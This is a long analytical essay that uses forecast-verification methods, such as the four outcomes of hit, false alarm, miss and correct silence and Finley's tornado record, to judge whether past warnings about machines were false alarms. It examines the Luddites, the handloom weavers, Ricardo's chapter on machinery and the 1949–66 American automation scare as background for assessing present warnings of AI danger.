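# Past warnings about robots and automation, and what they say about warnings of AI danger

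## What counts as a false alarm

For two centuries people have warned that automatic machines would do serious harm. British textile workers feared that powered looms would take their livelihoods. Later warnings concerned factory automation, robots, computers that could not handle the year 2000, microscopic machines that copy themselves, autopilots and, most recently, artificial intelligence (AI), meaning computer systems that do work that otherwise requires human intelligence. Some people expected mass unemployment, and others expected breakdowns or catastrophe. Some of what they predicted happened, but much of it never did, or came late, or hurt fewer people than they had said.

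Past warnings about robots and automation matter again because current warnings about AI are so grave. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who was leaving the AI company Anthropic, wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of that within ten years above 10%, as Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* recounts. A common reply is that people feared earlier machines too, and were wrong. PJ Media's *Free AI* (2026) makes this argument briefly, saying that somebody once predicted automation would cause 15% unemployment, but automation came and there are now more jobs than before.

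That reply may well be sound, but the column does not say who predicted 15%, for which country or by what year, so nobody can tell whether the forecast failed. Longer lists are also hard to judge. PJ Media's *AI Is Going to Destroy Us All* (2026) groups the year 2000 problem, acid rain and the hole in the ozone layer with fears that train travel would wreck the human body and that recorded music would ruin culture. Governments agreed in 1987 to phase out the chemicals that were destroying ozone, but nobody had to take comparable action to stop train travel from wrecking the human body. To learn anything from such a list, one has to score each warning by the same rules and also score the warnings that came true.

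### Four outcomes

Weather forecasters have a standard method for scoring warnings. CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research centre, describes it in a guide to checking forecasts, and it works just as well for a smoke detector. On any given night, there may or may not be a fire, and the detector may or may not sound.

| | Fire | No fire |
|---|---|---|
| Detector sounds | Hit | False alarm |
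| Detector stays silent | Miss | Correct silence |

Forecasters call the last box a "correct negative". Suppose a tenant keeps a diary of a smoke detector but writes in it only when burnt toast sets off the alarm. After ten years the diary has forty entries, all false alarms. The tenant still can't tell whether the detector is any good, because the diary leaves out any fires the detector caught in time or missed.

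Real statistics can mislead in the same way. Dust, steam and fog all set off fire alarms. *Identifying Characteristic Fire Properties with Stationary and Non-Stationary Fire Alarm Systems* cites official figures showing that automatic systems produced 42.7% of Poland's false fire alarms in 2021 but only 1.3% of its real ones. This comparison can make the systems look worse than they are, because an alarm counts as real in those figures only if firefighters still had to stop a fire from spreading when they arrived. If a detector went off and somebody smothered the fire with a blanket, the alarm presumably wasn't counted as real.

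Sergeant John Finley's tornado forecasts show how a record with all four boxes filled differs from a list. In March 1884 he began to forecast, twice a day, whether tornadoes would form in each of eighteen regions of the United States. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts* gives the full count of 2,803 forecasts. He predicted a tornado 100 times and was right 28 times. He predicted no tornado 2,703 times, and a tornado came 23 of those times. Finley was proud of his accuracy of 96.6%. A critic then pointed out that predicting "no tornado" every time would have been 98.2% accurate.

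If a critic had published only Finley's 72 false alarms, every item would have been true, but Finley would have looked like a crank. Readers could not have learned from that list that a tornado followed 28% of his warnings, compared with fewer than 2% of all his forecasts. A tornado was about fifteen times as likely when he had warned of one as it was on average.

Most lists of past technology panics include only fears that proved unfounded. Grady and Castro's *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution* describes a "tech panic cycle" in which fear of a new tool rises, peaks and fades as the public gets used to it, with printed books, recorded sound and motion pictures as examples. The examples are well documented, but they are all technologies that people went on to live with happily. The cycle's fourth and last stage is the failure of the predicted apocalypse to arrive,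 so the cycle excludes any fear that turned out to be justified. A list of only vindicated warnings would be no better, because it would leave out the false alarms. Claremont Graduate University's *Signal Detection* uses a memory test to show why both are needed: one person recognises 75% of the items seen before and another only 70%, but the first also "recognises" 24% of the new items and the second 5%, so the first person's higher recognition rate doesn't establish a better memory.

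Reassurances belong in the table too. *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* (Hong, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, put the chance of an AI doomsday at 0%. That forecast goes in the bottom row. If disasters are rare, a person who always forecasts "no disaster" will be right nearly every time, like the imaginary rival to Finley, but will miss every disaster.

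The table needs two refinements before it fits machines. First, a miss also includes a serious harm that followed an ignored warning. The person who gave the warning deserves credit for a correct forecast, but the warning did everyone else no more good than silence. Second, near misses need to be separated from correct silences. *False Alarms and Near Misses*, Mackie's briefing note for people who issue disaster warnings, defines a near miss as an event that came without a warning and could have caused harm but didn't. The table would count this as a correct silence, even though the lack of harm was luck.

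A high share of false alarms does not by itself make a detector bad, either. Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, works through the case of an animal that hears a noise which might be a lion. Running away costs 100 calories and a lion attack costs 10,000. If running gives complete protection, it pays whenever

probability of a lion > cost of running ÷ cost of an attack = 100 ÷ 10,000 = 1%.

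An animal that runs from noises that each have a 1% chance of being a lion will run unnecessarily 99 times in 100, and it will be behaving sensibly. Similarly, CAWCR says that deliberately overforecasting fog at airports may be justified because the consequences of missing it are so serious.

The argument depends on the response being a small burden, though. Getting out of bed for burnt toast is a minor inconvenience, but halting a line of research, or an industry, could cause large losses. If a precaution does half as much harm as it would prevent, it is worth taking only when the harm it guards against is more likely than not. False alarms also do damage. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) found that a one-standard-deviation rise in the share of tornado warnings that prove false is associated with 12% to 29% more expected deaths. So it is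 reasonable to ask how past warnings turned out before acting on a new one. Mackie adds that people who understand why a false alarm happened will usually respond to the next warning as readily as before, which is a good reason to investigate the causes of false alarms.

### Taking a warning apart

Explaining why a warning failed requires knowing which part of it failed. The later sections compare cases using the working scheme below. It starts from the forecasters' four outcomes, but the rest of it is not established in the literature.

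A warning about a machine normally contains two claims. The capability claim is that machines will be able to do X by date Y. The harm claim is that damage Z will follow once they can. Most warnings also contain an assumption, often unstated, that nobody will prevent the damage.

A warning from late 2026 includes a capability claim, a harm claim and an effort to prevent the harm. TechCentral.ie's *Time to take the emotion out of the great AI debate* describes reports that AI could break the encryption that protects banks and governments, or would soon be able to, perhaps within a few months. Attackers would then get at whatever the encryption protects. OpenAI, Anthropic, Alphabet and other firms were urging organisations to switch to "post-quantum" cryptography, which is meant to withstand quantum computers, so the people who gave the warning were also trying to keep it from coming true.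 If the banks are running normally some years from now, it may be because AI never learned to break the encryption, because it did but attackers made little use of it, or because the banks switched in time. A columnist looking back could call the warning a false alarm in all three cases, but it would be one only in the first two.

People who warn of a danger occasionally say outright whether they think it can be prevented. In 1979 the political scientist Hans Morgenthau said that the world was heading for a nuclear war and that he believed nothing could be done to prevent it. Mueller (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, quotes him as one of a long line of alarmists, the latest of whom worry about AI. Mueller says the international system turned out to be quite stable, and takes this as support for the view that human society can restrain a dangerous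 innovation once it decides to. But those are two different explanations. Morgenthau was wrong about the danger if the system was stable anyway, but if people restrained the weapons, he may have been right about the danger and wrong only about what could be done. In that case, his example is a rather poor argument for ignoring the next warning.

### The verdicts

| Verdict | What happened | Is it a false alarm? |
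|---|---|---|
| Borne out | Machines could do X, and Z followed | No, it is a hit |
| The machine came late | Machines could not do X by date Y | Yes, but the harm claim remains untested |
| The harm did not follow | Machines could do X, nobody took precautions that would have stopped Z, and Z did not come | Yes |
| The harm was averted | Machines could do X, and people took precautions that stopped Z | No |
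| True for some people but not in total | Z struck a trade, a region or a generation, while the overall figures barely moved | Only if the warning was about the total |
| Not yet due | Date Y, or the date given for Z, is still to come | No score either way |

The second verdict is easy to overinterpret. If a machine is twenty years late, the person who promised it judged the engineering badly, but the delay is not evidence about how the machine will affect people when it arrives.

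The verdict that people averted the harm needs the most evidence, because the harm does not occur either when a precaution works or when the fear was groundless. This is called the prevention paradox, and the year 2000 problem is the usual example. A warning that did not come true should not be credited with averting harm by default. The best check is to look at what happened to those who took no precautions, which in the encryption example would be the banks that kept their old encryption.

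Arguments about jobs mostly depend on the fifth verdict. Messer (2026), the co-founder of a technology company, says in his commentary *The death of humanity* that every earlier technological revolution created more employment than it destroyed, "on a lag". That claim is about total employment, and a forty-year-old weaver whose trade disappears gets nothing from an industry that starts hiring thirty years later. Mint's *Why fears over an AI apocalypse could do India good* acknowledges that machines eventually brought new industries and greater wealth, but adds that "not every worker got the benefit". Grady and Castro's chapter on recorded sound relies on totals, as Messer does. They call the musicians' fears for their jobs unfounded and point out that live music in the United States now earns far more than it did in the 1970s. But revenue today doesn't show whether a musician who played in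 hotels and restaurants in 1932, when the jukebox came in, kept the work. Before judging whether a warning about jobs was a false alarm, one has to settle whose jobs it was about.

Coxon's warning runs to about 2030 and Hubinger's to about 2036, and until then neither counts as a failure or a success. Messer objects that the "doomers" have moved the goalposts, because before 2023 they warned of lost jobs and since then they have warned of human extinction. Even if the same people made both predictions, they are separate warnings about different harms. If the jobs warning failed, that is a reason to trust those people less, but it does not show that the extinction warning is false.

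Some warnings give no date, so they can't fairly be counted as false alarms. TechCentral.ie's *Don't panic! It's always been like this!* quotes the computing pioneer Alan Turing, who said on BBC radio that "we should have to expect the machines to take control", and responds that we are still here. As quoted, the remark has no deadline, so the passage of time can't show it to be false, which is a weakness in the warning.

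Warnings stated as probabilities are also hard to judge. Mueller fairly complains that someone who gives AI a 10% chance of wiping out humanity within a decade can claim to have been 90 percent right if the decade passes quietly. Mackie would see nothing wrong with that, because a quiet outcome doesn't refute a sound warning, just as a house that didn't burn doesn't show that insuring it was a mistake. That is true, but insurers know roughly how often houses burn. Weather forecasters check their 10% forecasts by collecting many of them and seeing whether the event followed about one time in ten. Nobody has enough comparable forecasts of human extinction to do the same. Readers can still score the parts of a warning that can be checked sooner, especially dated claims about what machines will be able to do.

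### The choice of cases

The later sections apply the scheme to seven cases: the machine-breakers and handloom weavers of early industrial Britain, the American automation scare of 1949 to 1966, forecasts of job losses to robots since 2013, the year 2000 computer problem, self-replicating nanorobots, cockpit automation, and recent warnings about AI models and agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own). People often cite most of these in arguments about AI. In each case the predictions are on record, and enough has happened since to check at least part of the outcome. Cockpit automation is also included because the warnings about it proved largely right, and a set made up only of failures would make warnings look less reliable than they are.

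The seven warnings are not a random sample, so the share that were false alarms may differ from the share among all warnings about machines. Writers repeat the famous cases because they make good stories, and an embarrassing prediction makes a better story than a dull one that came true. Starting from known warnings also leaves the bottom row of the table nearly empty, because there is no prediction to look up for a harm that nobody foresaw.

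## Machine-breakers and handloom weavers, 1811 to the 1840s

The first Luddites were British textile workers, many of whom earned their living at machines, though the word now means somebody who dislikes new technology. On 11 March 1811 armed men attacked a stocking factory at Arnold, near Nottingham, and destroyed knitting frames of a new type that made wide fabric for cheap seamed stockings. They claimed to follow "General Ludd", a mythical leader. The reference publisher EBSCO, which describes the attack, writes that Luddism survives in the popular imagination as "a model of futile opposition to progress".

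### What the Luddites wanted

The Luddites' own demands were much narrower than that. On 1 January 1812 the framework knitters of the Nottingham area issued a declaration from "Ned Lud's Office, Sherwood Forest", reproduced in Marxists Internet Archive's *The Luddites and the Combination Acts*. They threatened to break frames that made "spurious articles", which they said were ruining the trade's reputation, and frames whose owners paid less than the prices agreed in 1809 and 1810 or paid wages in something other than coin. The declaration did not threaten employers who made sound goods and paid the agreed rate in coin. The knitters claimed legal authority for their actions under a charter from Charles II.

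Frame-breaking was already an old tactic. History of Information's *William Felkin Reports that Luddism Began with the Destruction of Stocking Frames* quotes an account of a dispute in London in about 1710 over how many apprentices a master could take. One master, Nicholson, had taken a great many. Unemployed journeymen threw about 100 frames out of the windows and beat masters and apprentices. They objected to employers filling the trade with cheap workers, not to the frame, which was the tool of their own trade.

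Motives varied by region. Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth (2015), in *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth*, say that the Nottingham men cared more about low wages and working practices than about mechanisation, and that Lancashire workers broke machines because they were a convenient target in a dispute with employers. Only the Yorkshire croppers, who finished woollen cloth, clearly set out to slow mechanisation. The National Archives' *The proclamation of Ned Ludd* puts more weight on the machines, and describes the Luddites as opposing employers who used them to replace skilled workers and drive down wages. The two accounts overlap, since a machine that lets an employer hire lower-paid workers also causes a dispute about pay.

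The Luddites also petitioned, protested in public and wrote to officials, but the state responded to the machine-breaking. The National Archives' *Why did the Luddites protest* reproduces a poster that offered a £200 reward after armed men in masks broke five frames in a knitter's house at Lenton. The government sent troops to the affected counties, and Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death. At York in January 1813 the authorities hanged 17 men and transported others to the colonies.

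The declaration of 1812 was a modest warning. The machines already existed, so it made no claim about what machines would be able to do, and the harm it warned of was the "utter ruin of our trade". The knitters did not predict that Britain would run out of work, though writers on economics argued about whether it would.

### Ricardo changes his mind

Thomas Mortimer wrote in 1772 that he never wished to see machines such as saw mills, because they would "exclude the labour of thousands of the human race". But Sir James Steuart had argued in 1767 that machines would throw people out of work only if they arrived very suddenly, and then only temporarily. John Stuart Mill, writing in 1848, doubted that improvements often hurt the working classes as a whole, even temporarily. Mokyr and colleagues, who collected these opinions, find that most writers accepted some short-run disruption but expected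 long-run gains.

The optimists could point to cotton spinning. Spinning 100 pounds of cotton took over 50,000 hours of work in the early 1700s and about 300 hours by 1795, according to figures in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024). Many spinners lost their work, but cheap yarn created a huge demand for weavers. Workers rioted against spinning machines in 1779 and then largely stopped.

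David Ricardo, one of the founders of modern economics, at first shared this confidence. In 1819 he told the House of Commons that machinery did not lessen the demand for labour. Two years later he withdrew the claim in a new chapter, "On Machinery", in the third edition of his *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*.

Ricardo had reasoned that if an improved machine quadrupled the output of stockings while demand only doubled, some stocking-makers would lose their jobs, but the capital used to pay them would still exist. Its owner would then use it to hire them to make something else. Ricardo now saw that the capital might still exist in a form that could not be used to pay wages.

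In his example, an employer has £20,000, with £7,000 in buildings and tools and £13,000 for wages. In a normal year the workers produce food and other necessaries worth £15,000. The employer keeps £2,000 as profit and has £13,000 left for next year's wages. Then one year he has half the workers build a machine.

| | Normal year | Machine under construction | Machine in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages paid | £13,000 | £13,000 | £5,500 |
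| Necessaries produced | £15,000 | £7,500 | £7,500 |
| Machine built | none | £7,500 | none |
| Employer's profit | £2,000 | £2,000 | £2,000 |

During the middle year the employer gets a machine worth £7,500 and only £7,500 of necessaries. He is as rich as before, but he can't pay anyone with a machine. After he takes his usual profit,

next year's wage fund = £7,500 − £2,000 = £5,500,

which is 58% less than before. He has no reason to mind. The machine and the remaining workers need to produce only £7,500 a year to replace the wages and give him the same profit.

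Workers lose only if total output falls, as it does here from £15,000 to £7,500, and the money for the machine comes out of wages. Ricardo thought that if the machine was productive enough to keep output from falling, workers would gain along with everybody else. He conceded that inventions arrive gradually and that employers mostly buy them with new savings, in which case the demand for labour grows more slowly but doesn't shrink. Any loss need not last, because cheaper goods let the employer save more and hire again. Ricardo opposed discouraging machinery, since capital would then go abroad and employ nobody in Britain.

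Acemoglu and Johnson reach a similar conclusion without treating wages as a fixed stock of food in an employer's barn, as few economists would now do. A firm's decision to hire depends on how much one more worker would add to its output, and this can fall while average output per worker rises. Ten people in a workshop might weave 100 yards a day, an average of 10 yards each. If new machines let two people weave 200 yards a day, the average rises to 100 yards, but a third person would add little because there would be almost nothing left to do.

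Economists disagree about how much Ricardo changed his mind. Acemoglu and Johnson see a substantial reversal, and think the distress of the cotton weavers probably caused it. Ricardo had rejected much the same argument when John Barton put it to him in 1817, but in 1819 he entered Parliament and sat on its committee on the poor laws. They infer the cause from this timing, and acknowledge that nobody has found the moment when he changed his mind. Mokyr and colleagues stress that he thought machinery harmed workers only in limited circumstances, and that he expected demand for labour to rise in the long run. The chapter supports both readings. Ricardo wrote that the workers' belief that machinery often harmed them was "not founded on prejudice and error", but he also expected new savings to make up for the loss soon.

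### What happened to the weavers

The handloom weavers are the best-documented casualties of the period. They were a different trade from the Nottingham knitters, although popular accounts often confuse the two. Their prosperity had itself depended on cheap machine-spun yarn. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, gives their weekly earnings as 75 old pence (240 to the pound) in 1770, 276 at the peak in 1805 and 75 again by 1830. The following figures, which Acemoglu and Johnson take from a statistical survey of 1910, show how the number of handloom weavers changed.

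| Year | Handloom weavers | Cotton factory workers | Weaver's weekly wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1806 | 184,000 | 90,000 | 240d |
| 1820 | 240,000 | 126,000 | 99d |
| 1831 | 240,000 | 187,000 | 75d (1830) |
| 1839 | 135,000 | 259,000 | |
| 1850 | 40,000 | 331,000 | |
| 1862 | 3,000 | 452,000 | |

The wages are rough averages, because weavers were paid by the piece and their output varied a lot. A parliamentary committee in 1835 calculated how much food a weaver's weekly income could buy, averaged over flour, oatmeal, potatoes and meat. The amount fell from 281 pounds around 1800 to 103 pounds in 1818–25. The weavers who testified were petitioning for help and may have exaggerated, but Acemoglu and Johnson note that witnesses with no sympathy for them described the same decline.

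For the first twenty-five years, the weavers mostly kept their work but got poorer. There were more of them in 1831 than in 1806, so the trade would have seemed healthy to anyone who looked only at employment. Most of the job losses came later, in the 1830s and 1840s.

It is less certain that the power loom caused the whole collapse. Britain had only 2,400 power looms in 1813 and 14,150 in 1820, against at least 100,000 by 1833. Yet some 85% of the fall in weavers' money wages between 1806 and 1830 had happened by 1820, and piece rates for muslin at Bolton were falling soon after 1800, when almost everybody still wove by hand. Weaving was cheap to take up and easy to learn, and the number of weavers rose by 30% between 1806 and 1820. Overcrowding probably caused much of the early fall in wages, and the power loom then made recovery impossible. By the mid-1820s a boy minding two power looms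 could produce up to fifteen times as much as a handloom weaver working at home.

Handloom weavers stayed in their trade even though by 1820 a cotton factory paid 124d a week, more than most of them earned. The historian David Landes blamed their obstinate attachment to independence. E. P. Thompson, a historian of the English working class, was more sympathetic, since a family working at home could at least choose its mealtimes and talk or sing at the loom. But Acemoglu and Johnson point out that the weavers had few other jobs to go to. Factories employed only 11,000 people in weaving in 1820 and preferred women and children, who were cheaper and easier to control, and no other industry in Lancashire was booming.

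### Jobs and wages in the whole economy

Mass unemployment did not follow. Acemoglu and Johnson agree with Mokyr and colleagues on this and on the ruin of the weavers. Crafts estimates that the amount of labour used in the British economy grew by 1.3% a year from 1800 to 1860, enough to more than double it. But the cotton workforce, counting both weavers and factory hands, fell from 427,000 in 1831 to 330,000 in 1847, and was above its 1831 level again by 1862. The displaced weavers' children found work in the mills and in new trades such as telegraphy.

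Scholars disagree more about wages. In *Engels' pause*, Allen (2009) estimates that output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while the average real wage (pay adjusted for the cost of living) rose by only 12%. Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose by 90% and the real wage by 123%. He named the early period of slow wage growth after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English workers in 1845. In Allen's account, new technology raised the demand for capital, which pushed up profits. Employers invested those profits, and wages began to catch up around the middle of the century, once enough capital had accumulated.

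Crafts disputes this. He corrects the 46% to 39%, and using newer data he finds that workers' share of national income rose from 56% in 1800 to 60% in 1860, whereas Allen has it falling to 44%. The difference comes largely from prices. British manufactures became cheaper faster than the things workers bought, so wages could keep up with the value of what workers made without buying much more. Profits did take a growing share of income, but on these figures it came from landlords' share. Estimates of the real wage also vary widely. Gregory Clark's series has it rising by 46.5% between 1780 and 1840, though Acemoglu and Johnson think Allen's price index is better.

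Even if the pause lasted as long as Allen says, machines may not have caused most of it. War and bad harvests made food expensive, and the population was growing by more than 1% a year. Crafts estimates that in earlier times such growth would have cut real wages by about a quarter. But the weavers' losses show up whichever price index one uses, and Crafts himself calls the effect of mechanisation on some workers "devastating".

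### A split verdict

This report classes the warning as true for some people but not in total. Mortimer feared that machines would shut thousands out of useful work, which did not happen in the country as a whole. But machinery did ruin particular trades, as predicted, for about a generation. Mokyr and colleagues call the transition "by and large a one-generation affair", which is fair, but a weaver who was 25 in 1806 was 59 by 1840, when average wages began their long rise. They also write that the Luddites' fears that machinery would impoverish workers "were not realized" in the end, but that is true only of workers as a group.

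Precautions don't explain the outcome either. Parliament left the weavers' pleas for help largely unanswered, and hanging machine-breakers did not help weavers' wages. Farm labourers had slightly more success with the "Captain Swing" riots of 1830–32, which slowed the spread of threshing machines. Mokyr and colleagues think those rioters were as angry about cheap Irish labour as about the machines, whereas Crafts cites newer evidence that they were responding to machines that had wiped out their winter earnings.

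Both sides of the argument about AI cite these events, and each is right about part of them. In a summary of their paper for the London School of Economics, Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth point to two centuries of rising living standards and "largely failed predictions" of calamity, though they add that displaced workers suffered real harm. MIT Stone Center (2026) retells the weavers' decline and Ricardo's change of mind as a lesson for the age of AI. Optimists see the recovery after 1850 as what machines eventually bring, but Acemoglu and Johnson argue that it was never automatic, because it depended on technologies that created new tasks for workers, and on trade unions and wider voting rights.

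## The American automation scare, 1949 to 1966

The Luddites feared for their own trades, but in 1949 the American mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that automatic factories could put whole classes of workers out of their jobs. He soon added that the Great Depression would look mild by comparison. By 1964 a group of American scientists and writers thought this was beginning to happen, and Congress set up a commission to investigate. The commission concluded that something other than automation had caused the unemployment of those years.

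### Wiener's factory without employees

Wiener taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. When a large company asked him whether it should start making automatic controls, he refused to help. On 13 August 1949 he wrote to Walter Reuther, president of the United Automobile Workers, to explain why. The letter, now titled *Father of Cybernetics Norbert Wiener's Letter to UAW President Walter Reuther*, described a small, cheap computer that would read thermometers and photoelectric cells and turn the shafts that work the machinery. Sensors would report the position of the shafts so the computer could correct its errors. Engineers could adapt the device to many industries by changing its program.

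Wiener thought this would lead to "the factory without employees", such as an automatic assembly line for cars. He guessed that a critical situation would arise in ten to twenty years, between 1959 and 1969. He thought mass industrial unemployment might come within two years if a war forced industry to replace workers who had gone to fight. He suggested that the unions could make such machines themselves and keep the profits for labour, or try to suppress the idea.

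In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener (1950) explained why he expected employers to buy the machines. A large scientific computer cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, but much of that went on designing each new model. He reckoned that a smaller standard machine, good enough to run a factory, would cost a few thousand. Canneries, steel-rolling mills and oil refineries already used something similar. He thought clerks were as exposed as manual workers, though corner shops and garages were safe. He argued that an automatic machine was, in economic terms, a slave, and that anyone who competes with slaves has to accept a slave's conditions. He predicted unemployment that would make the depression of the 1930s "seem a pleasant joke".

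Both parts of this warning are unusually clear. The capability claim has a date, and the harm claim is large enough that nobody could miss it. Wiener admitted that the date was a rough estimate on an economic question, where he was no expert. In the revised edition of 1954 he was also less pessimistic, because he had met business managers who took the danger seriously. (In 1960 he gave a separate warning, about machines that pursue the wrong purposes.)

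The Korean War began in June 1950, but Wiener had a war with a major power in mind in the book, so his two-year forecast was never fairly tested. American unemployment fell to 2.9% in 1953.

### The Triple Revolution

After the Korean War, each recovery left unemployment higher than the one before. A recession then raised it from 5.0% in June 1959 to 7.1% in May 1961, according to the economics blog Conversable Economist. *Time* magazine ran an article called "The Automation Jobless", in which one expert ranked automation as the country's second most important problem, after peace. In the speech where he proposed putting a man on the Moon, President Kennedy also asked Congress for a programme to retrain several hundred thousand workers.

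In March 1964 the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution, whose members included the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal, published the best-known warning of the period. The three revolutions were in weapons, human rights and "cybernation", the Committee's word for combining computers with self-regulating machines.

The Committee worried chiefly about how people would get money to spend. Most people get it from a job. A worker replaced by a machine has to live on small government benefits and buys less. Firms then sell less and lay off more workers, even though the machines could make enough for everyone. The Committee concluded that the link between jobs and incomes was "being broken" and that the government should guarantee everyone an adequate income as a right.

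It gave several pieces of evidence:

- Output per hour of work had grown by more than 3.5% a year in 1961, 1962 and 1963, faster than at any earlier period it considered.
- Unemployment had stayed at or above 5.5% throughout the 1960s, and stood at about 30% among Black teenagers. Counting people who had given up looking, the Committee thought that over 8 million people wanted work, twice the official figure.
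- Of 4.3 million new jobs between 1957 and 1962, well over half were in the public sector. Private industry had created only about 200,000 "through its own efforts".

The Committee drew some testable predictions from this. It said that raising demand fast enough to employ everyone had proved impossible and would get harder each year, that private firms would create no significant number of jobs, and that Black unemployment could not be expected to drop substantially.

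The sociologist Daniel Bell replied in The New York Review of Books in August 1965. He accepted that output per hour had grown by about 3% a year since the war, compared with 2% before it. But he pointed out that much of the acceleration came from farming, where surplus workers had left for better-paid factory jobs. In manufacturing the rate was only 2.5%. The Committee's figure for 1961–63 covers different years, so this does not refute it. But three years is a short period, and output per hour usually climbs quickly after a recession, as firms put idle capacity back to work.

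Bell's argument was stronger when he looked at how industry used computers. He cited a Labor Department study of 36 large industries over the coming decade. It found no likelihood of computerisation in 16 of them, and six more would use computers only in their offices. The other 14 might use computers to control production, but eight of those, such as oil refining and electric power, were already highly mechanised. *Fortune* magazine had found that, ten years after computers came into use, no major American industry had a fully automated process.

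### The Commission's arithmetic

Congress created the National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress in August 1964. Its fourteen members included Bell, the economist Robert Solow and Reuther, to whom Wiener had written fifteen years before. The commission published its report, *Technology and the American Economy*, in February 1966.

The Commission started from a piece of bookkeeping. Suppose that 100 people make 100 tons of goods a year, and that a better machine lets each of them make 3% more. Then 97 people can make the same 100 tons, and three lose their jobs unless customers buy 3% more. If two school-leavers also come looking for work, customers have to buy about 5% more. If everybody works slightly shorter hours, the necessary increase is a little smaller. Approximately, then,

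yearly rise in the unemployment rate = growth in output per hour + growth in the labour force − fall in hours − growth in output.

The table applies this to the Commission's figures, in per cent a year, assuming that the labour force grew as fast after 1960 as before.

| | 1953–60 | 1960–65 | Expected for 1965–70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output per hour (post-war trend) | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Labour force | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
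| Fall in hours | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Growth needed to hold unemployment level | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| Actual growth in output | 2.4 | 4.6 | |

Output growth fell short by 1.6 points a year between 1953 and 1960, so unemployment should have risen by about 11 points. It rose only from 2.9% to 5.6%, or about 0.4 points a year. The Commission likewise said that 0.4 points of extra growth would have prevented the rise, a figure based on the productivity growth actually recorded rather than the trend. Output per hour must therefore have grown more slowly than its trend in those years. Weak demand may have held it down, since firms often keep staff on when orders fall, but a wave of automation should have pushed it up.

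After 1960 the opposite happened, and unemployment fell by 1.5 points in five years. The Committee had been right that output per hour was now growing faster than its trend, which is probably why unemployment fell only about half as much as the table implies.

Faster productivity growth and slower growth in demand raise unemployment equally, so the formula can't show which is to blame. The Commission, which wrote that "technology eliminates jobs, not work", blamed demand because output growth had changed the most. It fell by 2.8 points, from 5.2% a year between 1947 and 1953 to 2.4% afterwards, while labour force growth rose by only half a point and the Commission found no sharp break in technical progress. The Commission also thought that deliberately slowing productivity growth would be disastrous, whereas the government could raise demand by cutting taxes or spending more.

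### The tax cut and the war

The government had already tried this remedy when it cut taxes in early 1964. Unemployment fell from 5.4% to about 4% by the time the Commission reported.

The pattern of the fall in unemployment is better evidence than its size. In 1965 the rate fell from 7.6% to 5.9% among people with eight years of schooling or less, and only from 1.5% to 1.4% among college graduates. This counts against the view, which some people held, that machines had become too complicated for workers with little schooling, who would stay unemployed even if demand rose. The Commission compared the labour market to a queue in which employers take the workers they like best from the front and reach further back when demand rises. Bell also cited work by Solow, which found that unemployment had not become more concentrated in particular regions or among the unskilled between 1950 and 1960.

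The Committee's prediction about Black workers was also wrong. Unemployment among nonwhite workers was 9.8% in 1964 and, according to official figures, 6.4% in 1969. It was still about twice the white rate, a disparity the Committee had complained about.

The Vietnam War complicates the test. By early 1966 military spending was adding to demand, and the draft was taking young men out of the civilian labour force. The Committee could also fairly claim to have anticipated this, because it had argued that military and space spending was hiding much of the unemployment. However, most of the fall in unemployment came before the war had expanded very far. The war also supports the Commission's diagnosis, because if machines had made workers unnecessary, extra spending of any kind would not have created jobs for them.

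### The people who did lose their work

Some workers were still hurt, and Howard Bowen, the Commission's chairman, listed the job losses in an introduction that was not part of the official report. Employment in coal mining had fallen by 46% between 1947 and 1954. Factories had 700,000 fewer production and maintenance jobs than at the end of the Korean War. Mechanical cotton pickers and harvesters had driven many Black workers off the land. These workers had reached the cities just as slow growth made jobs scarce and factories were cutting the semi-skilled jobs they might have filled.

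The report describes the displacement from farming as the most profound of all. After the war, output per hour on farms grew by 5.7% a year but total farm output grew by only 1.4%, and the number of farmers and farm workers fell from 8.2 million in 1947 to 4.8 million in 1964. The Commission wrote that many of those who left "exchanged rural poverty for an urban ghetto".

Machines did not cause all of these losses. Bell attributed the decline in coal mining to competition from oil and natural gas, which would have closed mines whatever methods the miners used. *Norbert Wiener on automation and unemployment* (2013), a forum post, quotes an estimate that the first wave of automation eliminated more than a million jobs, 160,000 of them held by members of Reuther's union. That is much higher than Bowen's estimate for factories, but the post does not explain how anyone separated these jobs from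 those lost for other reasons.

Reuther signed the Commission's report but added a comment, which four other members supported, regretting that the report "lacks the tone of urgency". The five accepted its analysis and agreed that the problems were economically solvable, but they feared that politicians would not bother to solve them. Two members from industry complained that the report gave technology too little credit.

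The Commission's recommendations were bolder than its diagnosis. It proposed that the government initially pay for 500,000 public service jobs for people who could not find other work, and that Congress study a guaranteed minimum income. The Committee had asked for a similar guarantee, arguing that jobs were disappearing, but the Commission wanted one mainly for people who could not work, such as the old and the disabled.

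### The forecast for 1975

The Commission also asked the Bureau of Labor Statistics to project employment in 1975, on the assumption that the government would keep unemployment down to 3%.

| | Projection for 1975 | Official figures for 1975 |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | 3% (assumed) | 8.5% |
| People in work | 88.7 million | about 86 million |
| Labour force | about 91 million (implied) | about 94 million |
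| White-collar share of jobs | 48% | about 50% |
| Farm share of jobs | 4% | about 3.5% |

The forecasters came close on the mix of jobs, but the unemployment rate they assumed was badly wrong. The economy had added some 15 million jobs since 1964, but more people wanted work than they had expected. *How accurate were projections of the 1980 labor force?* (Fullerton, 1982) reports that earlier reviews of the Bureau's projections for 1970 and 1975 had found the same fault, with the projections including too many men and too few women.

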